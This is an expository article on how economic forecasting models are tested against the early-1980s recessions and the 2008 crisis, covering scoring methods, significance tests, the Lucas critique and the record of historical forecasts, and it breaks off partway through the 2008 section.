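# Testing forecasting models on recessions and crises: the early 1980s, 2008 and COVID-19 as test periods

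## How forecasts are tested on past data, and why crises are singled out

An economic forecasting model is a set of equations or a computer algorithm that uses past figures for output, prices, interest rates or employment to predict future ones. Central banks use such predictions to help set interest rates, and governments and investors use them to plan. Because new data take years to accumulate, economists usually test a model on the past. They work out what it would have predicted at earlier dates and compare those predictions with what happened. These tests often use three periods of US history: the recessions of the early 1980s, the financial crisis of 2008 and the COVID-19 pandemic. The recessions in these periods lasted 42 months in total. With so little crisis data, an economist can wrongly trust a model because it was accurate in quiet years or because it got a few crisis quarters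 right.

### The out-of-sample test

Suppose an economist wants to know how well a model would have forecast GDP growth since 1985. She fits the model to data from 1960 to the end of 1984, choosing the coefficients that match those data most closely, and uses it to forecast growth in the first quarter of 1985. She then adds that quarter's data, refits the model, forecasts the second quarter, and repeats the process until the data run out. Each outcome minus its forecast is a forecast error, and the period these errors cover is the test window. The test is out-of-sample because each forecast comes from a model fitted only to earlier data.

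The restriction matters because a model with enough coefficients can match almost any past, including what happened by chance. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, a survey of the field, recommends the procedure as a reality check for this reason. It can still mislead, because an economist who lived through 2008 can try many models and report the one that would have predicted it. Rossi also credits the econometrician Francis Diebold with the objection that holding data back discards information, and that a researcher with a question about one particular feature of a model may do better with a test on the full sample.

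The economist must also decide how much past data to use. With an expanding window, each new fit uses everything since 1960. With a rolling window, it uses only a fixed span, such as the latest twenty years, and the oldest quarter drops out whenever a new one is added. Rolling windows adapt faster if the economy has changed, but their estimates are noisier. The choice matters for crises because a twenty-year window ending in mid-2007 contains two short recessions and nothing from the 1970s or early 1980s, while an expanding one still includes the oil shocks and the very high interest rates that followed. Models need not be refitted every quarter. In *LGB+*, a test of a new machine-learning method against older ones, Goulet Coulombe (2026) used an expanding window that began in 1961 and refitted the models every eight quarters.

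Data revisions cause a subtler difficulty. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of GDP within weeks and then revise it, so the growth figure for a given quarter depends on when the data were retrieved. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026), a post on an economics blog, recorded an upward revision of 0.9 percentage points, at an annual rate, to growth in the third quarter of 2026, while an annual revision lowered industrial production. Two months earlier, Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) had recorded a revision of 0.7 points to second-quarter growth. Economists call the data as they stood on a given date a data vintage. A test that uses only today's revised figures gives the model better information than any forecaster had at the time, which is one form of look-ahead bias.

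Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, put the average size of GDP revisions above one percentage point. In their own test, for every month from August 1999 to December 2024, they took the figures as they stood that month from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's archive, fitted each model to them, and forecast up to 123 monthly series. They scored the forecasts against the figures published about six months after the target date, so that revisions made years later would not count as forecasting mistakes. They concede that a small amount of later information still entered the test, because they chose which series to leave out and how to transform the others based on earlier work that used the full revised sample.

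The last element is the horizon, or how far ahead the forecast looks. Goulet Coulombe forecast one, two and four quarters ahead. Carriero and colleagues used horizons from twelve months down to zero. A forecast at horizon zero is called a nowcast, and it estimates the current month or quarter before the official figure appears.

### The kinds of model

The simplest model in regular use is the autoregression, which forecasts a variable from its own past values; an AR(1) uses one past value and an AR(4) uses four. A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several variables from their joint past. It has many coefficients, so the Bayesian version (BVAR) pulls them towards simple values to keep the model from fitting noise. A dynamic factor model condenses many indicators into a few common movements and forecasts from those. Regime-switching models let the coefficients change when the economy moves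 between states, typically an expansion and a recession.

All of these are statistical summaries of the past, whereas a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model derives its forecasts from assumptions about how households, firms and the central bank behave. Rossi notes that policy institutions mostly use structural models of this type to study what would happen under a different policy, and forecast with the statistical ones. Other forecasts combine models with a good deal of judgement. The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) has collected US forecasts of this kind every quarter since 1968, and Federal Reserve staff prepare another, the Greenbook forecast, for policy meetings. The Fed publishes the Greenbook about five years later.

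Machine-learning methods make fewer assumptions about how predictors relate to the outcome. A random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees, each of which sorts past quarters into groups by a series of yes-or-no splits. Gradient boosting adds small trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Kernel ridge regression fits a smooth curve by giving more weight to past quarters that resemble the present one. Pretrained models, the newest family, have already been trained on a large body of text or time series. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) compares several of them, including TabPFN, which was trained on millions of artificial data tables. TabPFN takes the economic history as an input and computes a forecast in a single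 pass.

Any of these can produce a single number, and many can also produce a density forecast, which attaches probabilities to all possible outcomes.

### Scores, benchmarks and luck

Write $e_t$ for the forecast error in quarter $t$ of a test window with $n$ quarters. The usual score is the mean squared error,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2 ,$$

or its square root, the RMSE, which is back in the units of the forecast, for instance percentage points of growth. Squaring gives large errors a heavy weight: a miss of six points counts as much as thirty-six misses of one point.

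An RMSE of two points means little on its own, since some variables and some decades are harder to forecast than others. Economists therefore divide it by the RMSE of a benchmark, a simple forecast that a model must beat to be worth using. A ratio of 0.90 means an RMSE 10% below the benchmark's. The benchmark is often an autoregression. *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, cites survey evidence that an AR(2) is generally hard to beat for GDP growth. In the tests by Carriero and colleagues, the median ratio to an AR(1) one month ahead was 0.991 for a BVAR and 0.979 for a factor model. Twelve months ahead, both medians were above one, and the BVAR beat the benchmark for only 17% of series, down from 53% one month ahead.

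A ratio can also improve because the benchmark got worse. After the pandemic, the benchmark autoregressions for unemployment and industrial production broke down. Goulet Coulombe warns that the ratios for those two variables are useful for comparing the models with one another, but not for judging whether any of them was accurate.

A ratio of 0.95 may reflect a better model or a lucky window. The standard check comes from Diebold and Roberto Mariano, in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995). Take models A and B, and for each quarter compute the difference between their squared errors, $d_t = e_{A,t}^2 - e_{B,t}^2$. If the models are equally accurate, the average difference $\bar d$ should be close to zero, and the test statistic measures how far from zero it is relative to its own uncertainty:

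$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V / n}}, \qquad \hat V = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k .$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of $d_t$, $\hat\gamma_k$ is its covariance with its own value $k$ quarters earlier, and $h$ is the horizon. The formula includes the covariances because forecasts four quarters ahead, made in successive quarters, share most of the same surprises. If the models were equally good, a statistic above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur about one time in twenty. The test works with any measure of loss, not just squared errors, and the forecast errors don't have to be normally distributed.

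The Diebold-Mariano test needs a fair number of quarters, and recessions supply few. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) found that with few observations and horizons beyond one step, the variance estimate $\hat V$ is often negative, so the test statistic cannot be computed. *Words Matter* (2025) compares a forecast based on the language of company documents with one based on an index of financial conditions. The text-based forecast was more accurate in the recession quarters of 2001, 2008–09 and 2020, but the Diebold-Mariano test on those quarters gave a p-value of 0.251. If the two forecasts were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

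### Why crises

Forecast errors do the most harm in a crisis. A central bank that expects growth of 2.5% and gets 2% does little harm, but one that fails to foresee a collapse keeps interest rates too high while firms close and banks run short of capital. This alone might justify giving crisis quarters extra weight in a test.

It is also hard to tell models apart using data from calm periods, as one of Rossi's theoretical examples shows. Suppose the outcome depends on a predictor $x$, such as credit conditions, through $y_t = \beta x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is unforecastable noise with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. A forecaster who knows the relation has an expected squared error of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. One who ignores credit and always forecasts the average has an expected squared error of roughly $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \beta^2\sigma_X^2$, where $\sigma_X^2$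 is the variance of $x$. The better model's advantage is therefore $\beta^2\sigma_X^2$, which is almost zero when credit conditions barely move. If $\beta$ and the noise variance both equal one, a predictor variance of 0.1 gives expected squared errors of 1.0 and 1.1, which would be hard to tell apart with forty quarters of data, while a predictor variance of 9 gives 1 and 10.

The month-by-month record in Carriero and colleagues' test fits this account. Their own model's lead over the AR(1) came mostly around the 2001 recession and in 2008–09, while the AR(1) was hard to beat in the mid-2000s and again from 2016 to 2019. Choosing a method by its results in a calm period can also mean rejecting one that does better afterwards. In *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026), forecasts that used broad macroeconomic data had average absolute errors about 13% to 19% larger over 2015–2019 than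 forecasts from inflation's own past, but did better at 19 of the 24 horizons over 2020–2024.

A hypothetical example shows why the choice of test period matters. Two models forecast growth over forty quarters, four of which fall in a crisis.

| | MSE, 36 calm quarters | MSE, 4 crisis quarters | MSE, all 40 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 36 | 4.5 |
| Model B | 1.2 | 9 | 1.98 |

Model A is more accurate in the calm quarters, but over the full window B's MSE is less than half of A's, because A typically misses by six points in the crisis and B by three. Which model is better depends on how often crises come. B's squared error is 0.2 higher than A's in each calm quarter and 27 lower in each crisis quarter, so B has the lower MSE if more than about one quarter in 136 is a crisis quarter. B scored better here because the forty-quarter window happened to contain four.

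The pattern also occurs in real data. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) compares two models that estimate the probability of recession. It scores each by the squared gap between that probability and the outcome (one for a recession, zero otherwise), so lower scores are better. The benchmark, a boosting model, was more accurate in expansions, scoring 0.015 against the other model's 0.031. But it scored 0.513 against 0.222 in recessions, which made it less accurate on the full sample, at 0.062 against 0.049.

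The Diebold-Mariano test is of limited help here. In the invented example, with forecasts one quarter ahead, the statistic is 1.95, just below the usual threshold despite the huge difference in MSE. If the forecasts are two quarters ahead and the crisis quarters are consecutive, it drops to 1.25. *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* (Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, 2024) traces the problem to the formula's assumption that the expected gap between the two models is constant over time. When one model is better in calm periods and the other in crises, $\hat V$ counts the shifts between the two states as noise, which makes the test less likely to detect a real difference. The paper's remedy is to measure the variance around a local average of $d_t$. This corrects the variance estimate, but the sample still contains just as few crises.

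Another reason to test on crises is that a model may be used under conditions that differ from those it was fitted on, and past crises are the closest available examples of such conditions. In economics, a regime is a period in which the relations between variables stay roughly stable, and a structural break is a lasting change in those relations. A test on a period that behaves differently from the fitting data is an out-of-regime test, which is harder than an ordinary out-of-sample test. *Stock Price Predictability and the Business Cycle via Machine Learning* (2023) set up such a test by fitting 21 models of stock returns to data without recessions, then testing them both in and outside recessions. Fifteen of the 21 had a higher MSE in recessions, but 16 did better in recessions when measured by the gain to an investor who followed the forecasts.

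### What a jump in errors proves

Rossi shows that a break in a model's parameters is neither sufficient nor necessary for a change in its forecasting performance. Neither a jump in forecast errors nor a steady level of errors therefore proves whether economic relationships have changed.

Suppose a forecaster of homebuilding ignores interest rates and always forecasts the average. The expected squared error is again $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \beta^2\sigma_X^2$, where $x$ is now the interest rate. Let the noise variance be 1. If homebuilding becomes twice as sensitive to interest rates, so that $\beta$ rises from 1 to 2, while the variance of interest rates falls from 4 to 1, the expected squared error stays at 5. A break in the relation is therefore not sufficient to raise the error. If $\beta$ instead stays at 1 and the variance of interest rates rises from 1 to 9, the expected squared error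 rises from 2 to 10, so a break is not necessary either.

Rossi uses "parameters" to mean only the coefficients that link predictors to the outcome, so the size of the shocks could still change in the second case, and it did. If the coefficients have moved, the forecaster needs a new fit or a new model. If the coefficients are the same but the shocks are larger, refitting won't help much, and the forecaster may need to add the missing predictor or state wider margins of error. A forecaster can't tell from a bad score in a crisis which of the two has happened. When the question is about forecasts, Rossi advises tracking accuracy directly, period by period, instead of testing for breaks, because an average can hide errors. For example, a forecast that always equals a country's average growth is too low in booms and too high in recessions, but it looks unbiased over a long enough window.

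### Why these three periods

Few crises are available for testing forecasting models. In the United States, quarterly data on enough variables for the larger models begin around 1960, and the six decades since provide roughly 250 observations. If a model needs fifteen or twenty years of data before its first forecast, the recessions of the 1960s and 1970s are used to fit the model, and the first recessions left to forecast are those of the early 1980s.

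The official dates of US recessions come from a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. An extremely deep decline can qualify even if it is short, as the committee decided the 2020 one did. NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* lists nine recessions since 1960.

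| Peak | Trough | Length in months |
|---|---|---|
| April 1960 | February 1961 | 10 |
| December 1969 | November 1970 | 11 |
| November 1973 | March 1975 | 16 |
| January 1980 | July 1980 | 6 |
| July 1981 | November 1982 | 16 |
| July 1990 | March 1991 | 8 |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 |
| December 2007 | June 2009 | 18 |
| February 2020 | April 2020 | 2 |

NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* dates a recession from the month after the peak through the month of the trough. The committee waits until it is confident before announcing either date, so forecasters at the time could not have known for certain which quarters would later count as the recession sample. Choosing test periods by their outcome in this way introduces a bias.

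Two of the six recessions since 1980 came in the early 1980s, only twelve months apart, and economists tend to treat them as one episode. *Predicting Economic Recessions Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes the early-1980s recession as the largest between the 1930s and 2008–09. The recessions of 1990–91 and 2001 were shorter and milder; in 2001, by the third official estimate, output shrank in only one quarter. Without those two, the three familiar test periods remain: the early 1980s, 2008 and COVID-19.

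The quarter-century between the recessions of the early 1980s and the 2008 crisis was unusually quiet. The volatility of output and several other aggregates fell sharply around the mid-1980s and stayed low until 2007, a period economists call the Great Moderation. NBER's recession dates give a rough measure of the change. The US economy was in recession for 59 of the 271 months from April 1960 to November 1982, and for 16 of the 301 months from then until December 2007.

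Models looked good from 1985 to 2007 partly because the economy was calm. Both variances in the expression $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \beta^2\sigma_X^2$ fall when the economy calms down, so the squared error falls even for a forecaster who has learned nothing. A test on those years would have shown small errors for nearly every method and small differences between methods. Fitting models to the same years did further harm, because a model that estimates its margin of error from two decades of small shocks assigns almost no probability to a shock as large as the one in 2008.

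The three episodes also had different causes. In the early 1980s the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to bring inflation down. In 2008 the trouble started in housing and spread through the banks, and in 2020 a virus and the measures against it shut down much of the economy within weeks. Good forecasts in all three would be stronger evidence for a model than good forecasts in three recessions of the same type. But there is only one case of each type of shock, and researchers differ on whether to include every case in the test. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026) scores normal times, 2008–09 and 2020–21 separately, and the ranking of its models changes from one period to the next. Carriero and colleagues left out every forecast for January to June 2020 because they thought the onset of the pandemic would distort the comparison.

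## The early 1980s: a change in monetary policy

Of the three usual test periods, only the early 1980s began with a deliberate change of policy. In October 1979, to bring down inflation, the Federal Reserve changed how it controlled money and interest rates. Two recessions followed within three years, and inflation fell much further than most forecasters expected.

### What the Federal Reserve changed

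Until then, as Kliesen and Wheelock (2020) describe in *Managing a New Policy Framework*, the Fed's policy committee had set a range for the federal funds rate, the interest rate at which banks lend reserves to one another overnight. The range was typically 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points wide, and the Fed's traders bought and sold securities to keep the rate inside it. The committee also had targets for the growth of the money supply, but when the two goals conflicted it usually put the interest rate first.

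On the evening of Saturday, October 6, 1979, the Fed's new chairman, Paul Volcker, called a rare press conference. Federal Reserve History's *Volcker's Announcement of Anti-Inflation Measures* recounts that he told reporters the Fed would manage the volume of bank reserves instead of the day-to-day interest rate. Banks hold reserves against their customers' deposits. If deposits grew faster than the Fed wanted, banks would need more reserves than it was supplying and would bid up the federal funds rate, the interest rate at which they borrow reserves from each other. The Fed's policy committee widened its range for that rate to four percentage points, with a floor of 11.5% and a ceiling of 15.5%.

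The rate had been close to 12% before the announcement. According to Kliesen and Wheelock, it reached 16% later that month and nearly 20% in early April 1980, then fell to 7.65% in early August, after the economy had entered a recession. It climbed to a second peak of 20% in June 1981, according to the financial news site Benzinga, a month before the longer recession began. Consumer price inflation had reached about 15% by the 1980 recession. In 1985 inflation was 3.3% on a broader index, the deflator for gross national product (GNP, the measure of output that most forecasters used before GDP).

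Oil prices and credit controls also shocked the economy in this period. The price of oil rose from about $15 a barrel in December 1978 to $39.50 by mid-1980. In March 1980 the Fed imposed credit controls at the Carter administration's request, and it lifted them in July. Volcker later blamed the controls for most of the 1980 recession, which he called "kind of artificial". A model that missed the downturn may therefore have failed to predict the policy change, the rise in oil prices, the credit controls or some combination of these.

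### Why past correlations could mislead

The new procedure changed how interest rates were determined. In the 1960s and 1970s, the committee moved the funds rate in small steps. After October 1979, the rate also moved whenever the public's demand for money changed. A two-point rise therefore no longer carried the same information about the Fed's intentions or what would happen next.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that the coefficients in a forecasting model reflect the policy in force when the data were collected. People base their decisions on their expectations, which depend partly on how the government and central bank behave. If the policy changes, people change their behaviour and the old coefficients are no longer correct. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

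A small invented example shows the mechanism. Let inflation this year, $\pi_t$, equal the inflation people expected plus a random shock, $\varepsilon_t$. The central bank lets a fraction $\rho$ of last year's inflation continue, and people know this, so

$$\pi_t = \rho\,\pi_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t .$$

An economist who fits this equation to data from a period when $\rho$ was 0.9 will find a coefficient of about 0.9. If inflation is now 10%, she forecasts 9%. But suppose the bank has decided to let only half of past inflation continue, and people believe it. Inflation is then near 5%, and her forecast is four points too high even though she estimated the equation correctly. If people don't believe the bank, they keep setting wages and prices for 9% inflation, and the bank can reach 5% only by reducing demand. Her forecasts of output are then wrong too. This second case fits an analysis by Marvin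 Goodfriend and Robert King, cited by Kliesen and Wheelock, in which the public doubted the Fed's new policy for several years and this made the loss of output larger.

Lucas was mainly criticising the use of models to compare policies. His argument matters to a forecaster only if policy changes during the forecast period, as it did in 1979. It also does not specify which coefficients will change or by how much, so testing is still needed to find out whether the policy change made forecasts much less accurate.

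### What forecasters predicted at the time

Forecasters did poorly in both recessions. Zarnowitz reports in *Has Macro-Forecasting Failed?* that they underestimated growth in 1980, when the recession was milder than they expected, and greatly overestimated it in 1982. As in earlier decades, the largest errors came around turning points and in recessions.

Zarnowitz (1992), in *The Record and Improvability of Economic Forecasting*, measured errors in one-year-ahead forecasts from 1971 to early 1985. He took the median forecast from five sources, including three commercial services and the survey now called the SPF, and divided the period into four blocks of fourteen quarters. Errors for output, inflation and unemployment were all largest in the last block, which began in late 1981. The average absolute error for real GNP growth was 2.4 percentage points in the last block, compared with 1.1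 to 1.8 in the earlier ones. Inflation forecasts in the last block were too high by 1.6 points on average, and the average absolute error was also 1.6, so nearly every error was an overestimate.

The same forecasts show a sharper contrast between expansions and recessions. The average absolute error for real growth was 1.2 points in 44 quarters of expansion and 3.0 points in 12 quarters of recession. In the recession quarters, the growth forecasts were too high by an average of 2.9 points.

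Zarnowitz thinks the economy is more fragile late in an expansion, when costs are rising and credit is getting tighter, so a shock that it would have absorbed earlier can tip it into recession. Forecasters can see these strains without knowing when they will contribute to a recession. They also have commercial reasons to be cautious about predicting a downturn, because clients dislike such predictions and a premature one is costly. In 1982 the usual early indicators of recovery improved well before the economy did, which probably led some forecasters to announce the recovery too soon.

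Averages over longer periods hide most of this. Zarnowitz found that forecasts of annual growth made the previous autumn had an average absolute error of 1.0 point over 1977–84, slightly better than the 1.2 of 1969–76. Zarnowitz and Braun (1993), in *Twenty-two Years of the NBER-ASA Quarterly Economic Outlook Surveys*, split the survey's record at the policy change into two halves, each containing two recessions, and found no large or systematic difference in accuracy between them. This suggests that recessions reduced the accuracy of these forecasts more than the new policy regime did. But the survey's respondents, unlike a model with fixed coefficients, could use judgement to adjust their forecasts when they saw the Fed acting differently.

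### A statistical model in live use

In May 1980 Robert Litterman, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, began issuing monthly forecasts from one such model, a BVAR with six variables: output, prices, business investment, a short-term interest rate, unemployment and the money supply. He did not adjust the forecasts by hand. *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* (Litterman, 1986) compared five years of these forecasts with those of Chase, DRI and Wharton, three commercial services that ran large models and adjusted the results by judgement.

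Litterman's first forecast had unemployment rising from 6.1% to above 11% by the end of 1982, while the three services expected a peak between 7.5% and 8.2%. Unemployment passed 10% in late 1982. The forecast was impressive but needed some luck, because the recession under way in May 1980 ended that July, and the one that pushed unemployment above 10% began a year later. Litterman suggests that the services may have moderated their forecasts for commercial reasons. A firm whose model predicted 11% might publish 9% to stay closer to its competitors' forecasts.

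Over the five years, the BVAR forecast output more accurately than the services did at most horizons, but prices much less accurately. Four quarters ahead, its RMSE for the level of real GNP was 1.8%, against 2.5% to 2.7% for the services. For the price level, it was 3.0%, against 1.3% to 1.6%. Litterman called the projection of accelerating inflation in 1983 and 1984 the model's outstanding failure.

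He also warned that the sample was small. He made the 52 four-quarter-ahead forecasts monthly, so they were far from independent. To see how much the scores could vary by chance, he simulated the BVAR's errors many times. The model's lead on output four quarters ahead was about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance, while its deficit on prices was about 3.6 standard errors. The early BVAR became known for predicting the 1981–82 recession, but the statistical evidence for its failure on inflation is much stronger than the evidence for its success on output.

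It is harder to say whether such models were better at turning points in general. In *Has Macro-Forecasting Failed?*, Zarnowitz writes that the BVAR was often more accurate than the commercial services within two quarters of the turning points of 1970–83. His other study gives less favourable figures for a non-Bayesian VAR. The table gives the RMSE for real GNP growth, in percentage points at an annual rate, averaged over horizons of one to six quarters.

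| | 1970–75 | 1975–80 | 1980–83 | Near turning points, 1970–83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| DRI | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Wharton | 2.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Plain VAR | 4.3 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The VAR was the least accurate of the four in the 1970s, but it beat two of the three services in 1980–83. It was again the least accurate near turning points. That comparison covers only seven turning points, four of which fell between January 1980 and November 1982, so close together that nearly every forecast from those years counts as being near one. The VAR also benefited from revised data, although Zarnowitz cites some evidence that this did not determine the result.

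The VAR consisted only of past correlations, so on a simple reading of the Lucas critique it should have deteriorated most after 1979. This was true of its interest-rate forecasts but not of its growth forecasts. Its RMSE for the three-month Treasury bill rate doubled from 1.8 points in 1975–80 to 3.6 in 1980–83. The services did almost as badly, with DRI's error rising from 1.9 to 3.4. Forecasts therefore deteriorated most for the variable whose rule had changed. But Rossi distinguishes broken coefficients from larger shocks, and a rate that the Fed allowed to swing by ten points would have been hard to forecast with any coefficients.

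The BVAR's success in the Volcker recessions was a poor guide to its later accuracy. McNees, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, followed its record to the end of 1989. Its forecasts of business investment were the most accurate in the early 1980s and the least accurate from 1985, both by a sizable margin. Its long-range forecasts of output got somewhat worse in the calm late 1980s, while most competitors' forecasts became far more reliable.

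### The break between money and spending

The relation between money and spending, on which the Fed had based its new procedure, failed most visibly. Velocity is total spending in the economy divided by the stock of money, so spending growth approximately equals money growth plus velocity growth. If velocity rises by a steady 3% a year, a central bank that wants spending to grow by 9% can aim for money growth of 6%. If velocity instead falls by 3%, the same money growth produces spending growth of only 3%, which is enough to turn a planned slowdown into a recession.

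Gordon's *The 1981-82 Velocity Decline* describes a sharp and persistent downward shift in velocity during 1981 and 1982, for both M1 (mainly cash and checking accounts) and the broader M2. Growth in total spending fell from an average of 10.4% a year in the three years before the third quarter of 1981 to 2.7% over the five quarters after it. Thornton (1983) writes that falling velocity worried the committee throughout 1982 and contributed to its decision that October to suspend M1 as a target.

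Economists disagreed about the cause. The Cleveland Fed's *Money and Velocity in the 1980s* (1989) points to deregulation and falling inflation, and finds that the demand for money had become more sensitive to interest rates. From January 1981, banks nationwide could offer interest-bearing checking accounts, which counted as part of M1. As inflation and market interest rates fell, people gave up less interest by keeping money in these accounts, so they held more of it for each dollar they spent.

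If that explanation is right, velocity changed partly because the Fed's policy was working, so the episode is a fairly close real-world example of the Lucas critique. *The Effects of Disinflationary Policies on Monetary Velocity* estimates that cutting average inflation by ten percentage points lowers the trend growth of velocity by three to five points. The actual slowdown in the 1980s was larger, especially for M1, so the fall in inflation cannot explain all of it. The paper also notes that forecasts based on the old trend systematically overpredicted inflation.

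People who relied on the link between M1 and spending had trouble seeing that it had broken. Lawrence Roos, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and a firm supporter of money targets, told the committee in November 1982 that double-digit inflation would return within a few years unless the Fed was ready to tighten policy. According to Kliesen and Wheelock, two of his bank's economists reported in 1983 that the link had remained strong up to the fourth quarter of 1982.

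The money supply was also one of the six variables in Litterman's BVAR, and a model fitted to the old relation would be expected to forecast too much inflation. The error may also have come partly from missing information about the currency market. When Litterman later added stock prices and the dollar's exchange rate to the model, the RMSE of its one-year-ahead price forecasts over the previous nine years fell by 32%.

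### Inflation forecasts before and after 1984

Many later tests of forecasting models start in 1984 or 1985, after the second recession. The choice has a large effect on the verdict about the Phillips curve, the relation between unemployment and inflation that economists have long used to forecast prices. In a common version inflation falls when unemployment is above a certain level, the NAIRU (non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment), and rises when it is below:

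$$\pi_{t+1} - \pi_t = -b\,(u_t - u^*) + \varepsilon_{t+1} ,$$

where $\pi_t$ is inflation over the past year, $u_t$ is unemployment, $u^*$ is the NAIRU and $b$ measures the strength of the effect. Atkeson and Ohanian, in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (2001), compared three sets of forecasts from such models with a naive forecast that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the last. None of the three was more accurate than the naive forecast.

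Their forecasts begin in 1984, as the San Francisco Fed (2002) points out. In 1999, James Stock and Mark Watson had reached the opposite conclusion, that forecasts based on the Phillips curve were the most accurate of those they tried. Their test included more volatile years and ended in 1996. Stock and Watson explained much of the conflict in 2007. Inflation became far less volatile after the early 1980s, which reduced the errors of every method. The naive forecast's errors shrank so much that a Phillips-curve model could no longer improve on it.

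As with credit conditions earlier, ignoring a predictor adds little to forecast error when the predictor barely moves. Let $b$ be 0.5 and the variance of $\varepsilon$ be 1. If the gap between unemployment and the NAIRU has a variance of 4, as it might when unemployment swings between 5% and 10%, the naive forecast has an expected squared error of 2.0, compared with 1.0 for a perfectly estimated Phillips curve. If the variance of the gap is only 0.5, the errors are 1.125 and 1.0. In practice a forecaster has to estimate both $b$ and the NAIRU, and modest errors in either could eliminate this small advantage.

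A test that starts in 1984 therefore can't show whether the relation has disappeared or unemployment has just varied too little to reveal it. It is poor evidence about what to expect if unemployment doubles. Adding the earlier years creates a different problem, because the relation may have changed. The San Francisco Fed lists a change of monetary policy among the possible reasons why the Phillips curve is unstable, since such a change alters people's inflation expectations. A central bank that reliably tightens policy when low unemployment threatens to raise inflation will also weaken the correlation that forecasters try to use. A model may therefore succeed in a test that includes the 1970s because of a relation that ended in the Volcker years.

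### What the period cannot test

An economist testing a model on the 1980 recession has only about eighty earlier quarters of data to fit it to, and today's data differ slightly from those used at the time. M1 is now defined differently from the measure the Fed was targeting, and for part of 1981 the Fed's policy committee followed a version adjusted for the new checking accounts.

Revisions matter most for quantities that nobody observes directly, such as the output gap (the difference between actual output and the level the economy could sustain). *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates* shows that many estimates of the gap appear useful for predicting inflation when economists calculate them from later data, but most of that usefulness disappears when they use only the data available at the time of the forecast.

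The financial system was also different. In 1979 most Americans could not earn interest on a checking account, and the government could still order limits on lending. Regulators later built a mortgage stress test from regional losses of the 1980s, but house prices did not collapse nationwide in these years. Good forecasts of 1982 show that a model can handle a recession in which the central bank raised interest rates, but they are little evidence that it can handle one that starts with losses at banks.

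Economists still test new models on these two recessions, but hindsight is harder to remove from such tests than bad data. Litterman noted that by the mid-1980s most large models had detailed equations for energy, which made them look good at forecasting the 1970s, although nobody had been using those equations when oil prices first jumped. He declined to compare his own improved BVAR with competitors' real-time forecasts for the same reason. According to Zarnowitz and Braun, Christopher Sims, who took over the model, reported in 1989 that changes which improved its past forecasts of inflation tended to worsen those of output.

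Forecasts published in 1980 and 1981 are free of hindsight, but they come from a small group. Zarnowitz notes that forecasters use largely the same data, hear the same news and influence one another. When his five sources all overestimated growth in 1982, they may have shared one mistake, which would be weaker evidence about their methods than five independent mistakes.

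## 2008: a financial crisis the models had no channel for

For most of 2008, forecasters expected slow growth, and few expected output to collapse as it did after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15. The main models at several central banks had no mechanism by which trouble among lenders could reduce output.

### The forecasts from late 2007 to mid-2009

In November 2007, SPF respondents expected growth of 2.2%, at an annual rate, in the first quarter of 2008. By February they had cut this to 0.7%, according to The Bond Buyer's *Philly Fed Forecasters See Much Weaker Growth*. They put the chance of a decline at 47% for the first quarter and 43% for the second, but still expected growth of 2.8% in each of the last two quarters of the year. The survey's summary said they were "not predicting a contraction". A news report, *Philadelphia Fed Survey Predicts No Recession*,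 adds that Goldman Sachs and UBS thought a contraction had already begun, which is consistent with the recession dates the NBER later set.

The table compares each survey's forecast for the following quarter with the third official estimate of growth, which appears about three months after the quarter ends. All figures are annual rates in percent, and the error is the outcome minus the forecast.

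| Quarter | Forecast one quarter earlier | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 Q1 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −1.2 |
| 2008 Q2 | 1.3 | 2.8 | +1.5 |
| 2008 Q3 | 1.7 | −0.5 | −2.2 |
| 2008 Q4 | 0.7 | −6.3 | −7.0 |
| 2009 Q1 | −1.1 | −5.5 | −4.4 |
| 2009 Q2 | −1.8 | −0.7 | +1.1 |

In August 2008 the respondents still expected the economy to grow in both remaining quarters of the year, according to a Philadelphia Fed release reprinted in the blog post *It is actually an aggregate forecast from a bunch of sources* (2008). By November, when Lehman had failed and the quarter was half over, they expected output to fall at a rate of 2.9%, less than half the actual decline. They also thought the recession had started in April and would last 14 months, according to The Bond Buyer's *Professional Forecasters See 14-Month Recession*. They caught up only in February 2009, when their forecast for the current quarter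 was −5.2%, close to the outcome of −5.5%, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Pessimism About Near-Term Growth Amid Deteriorating Conditions in the Labor Market* (2009).

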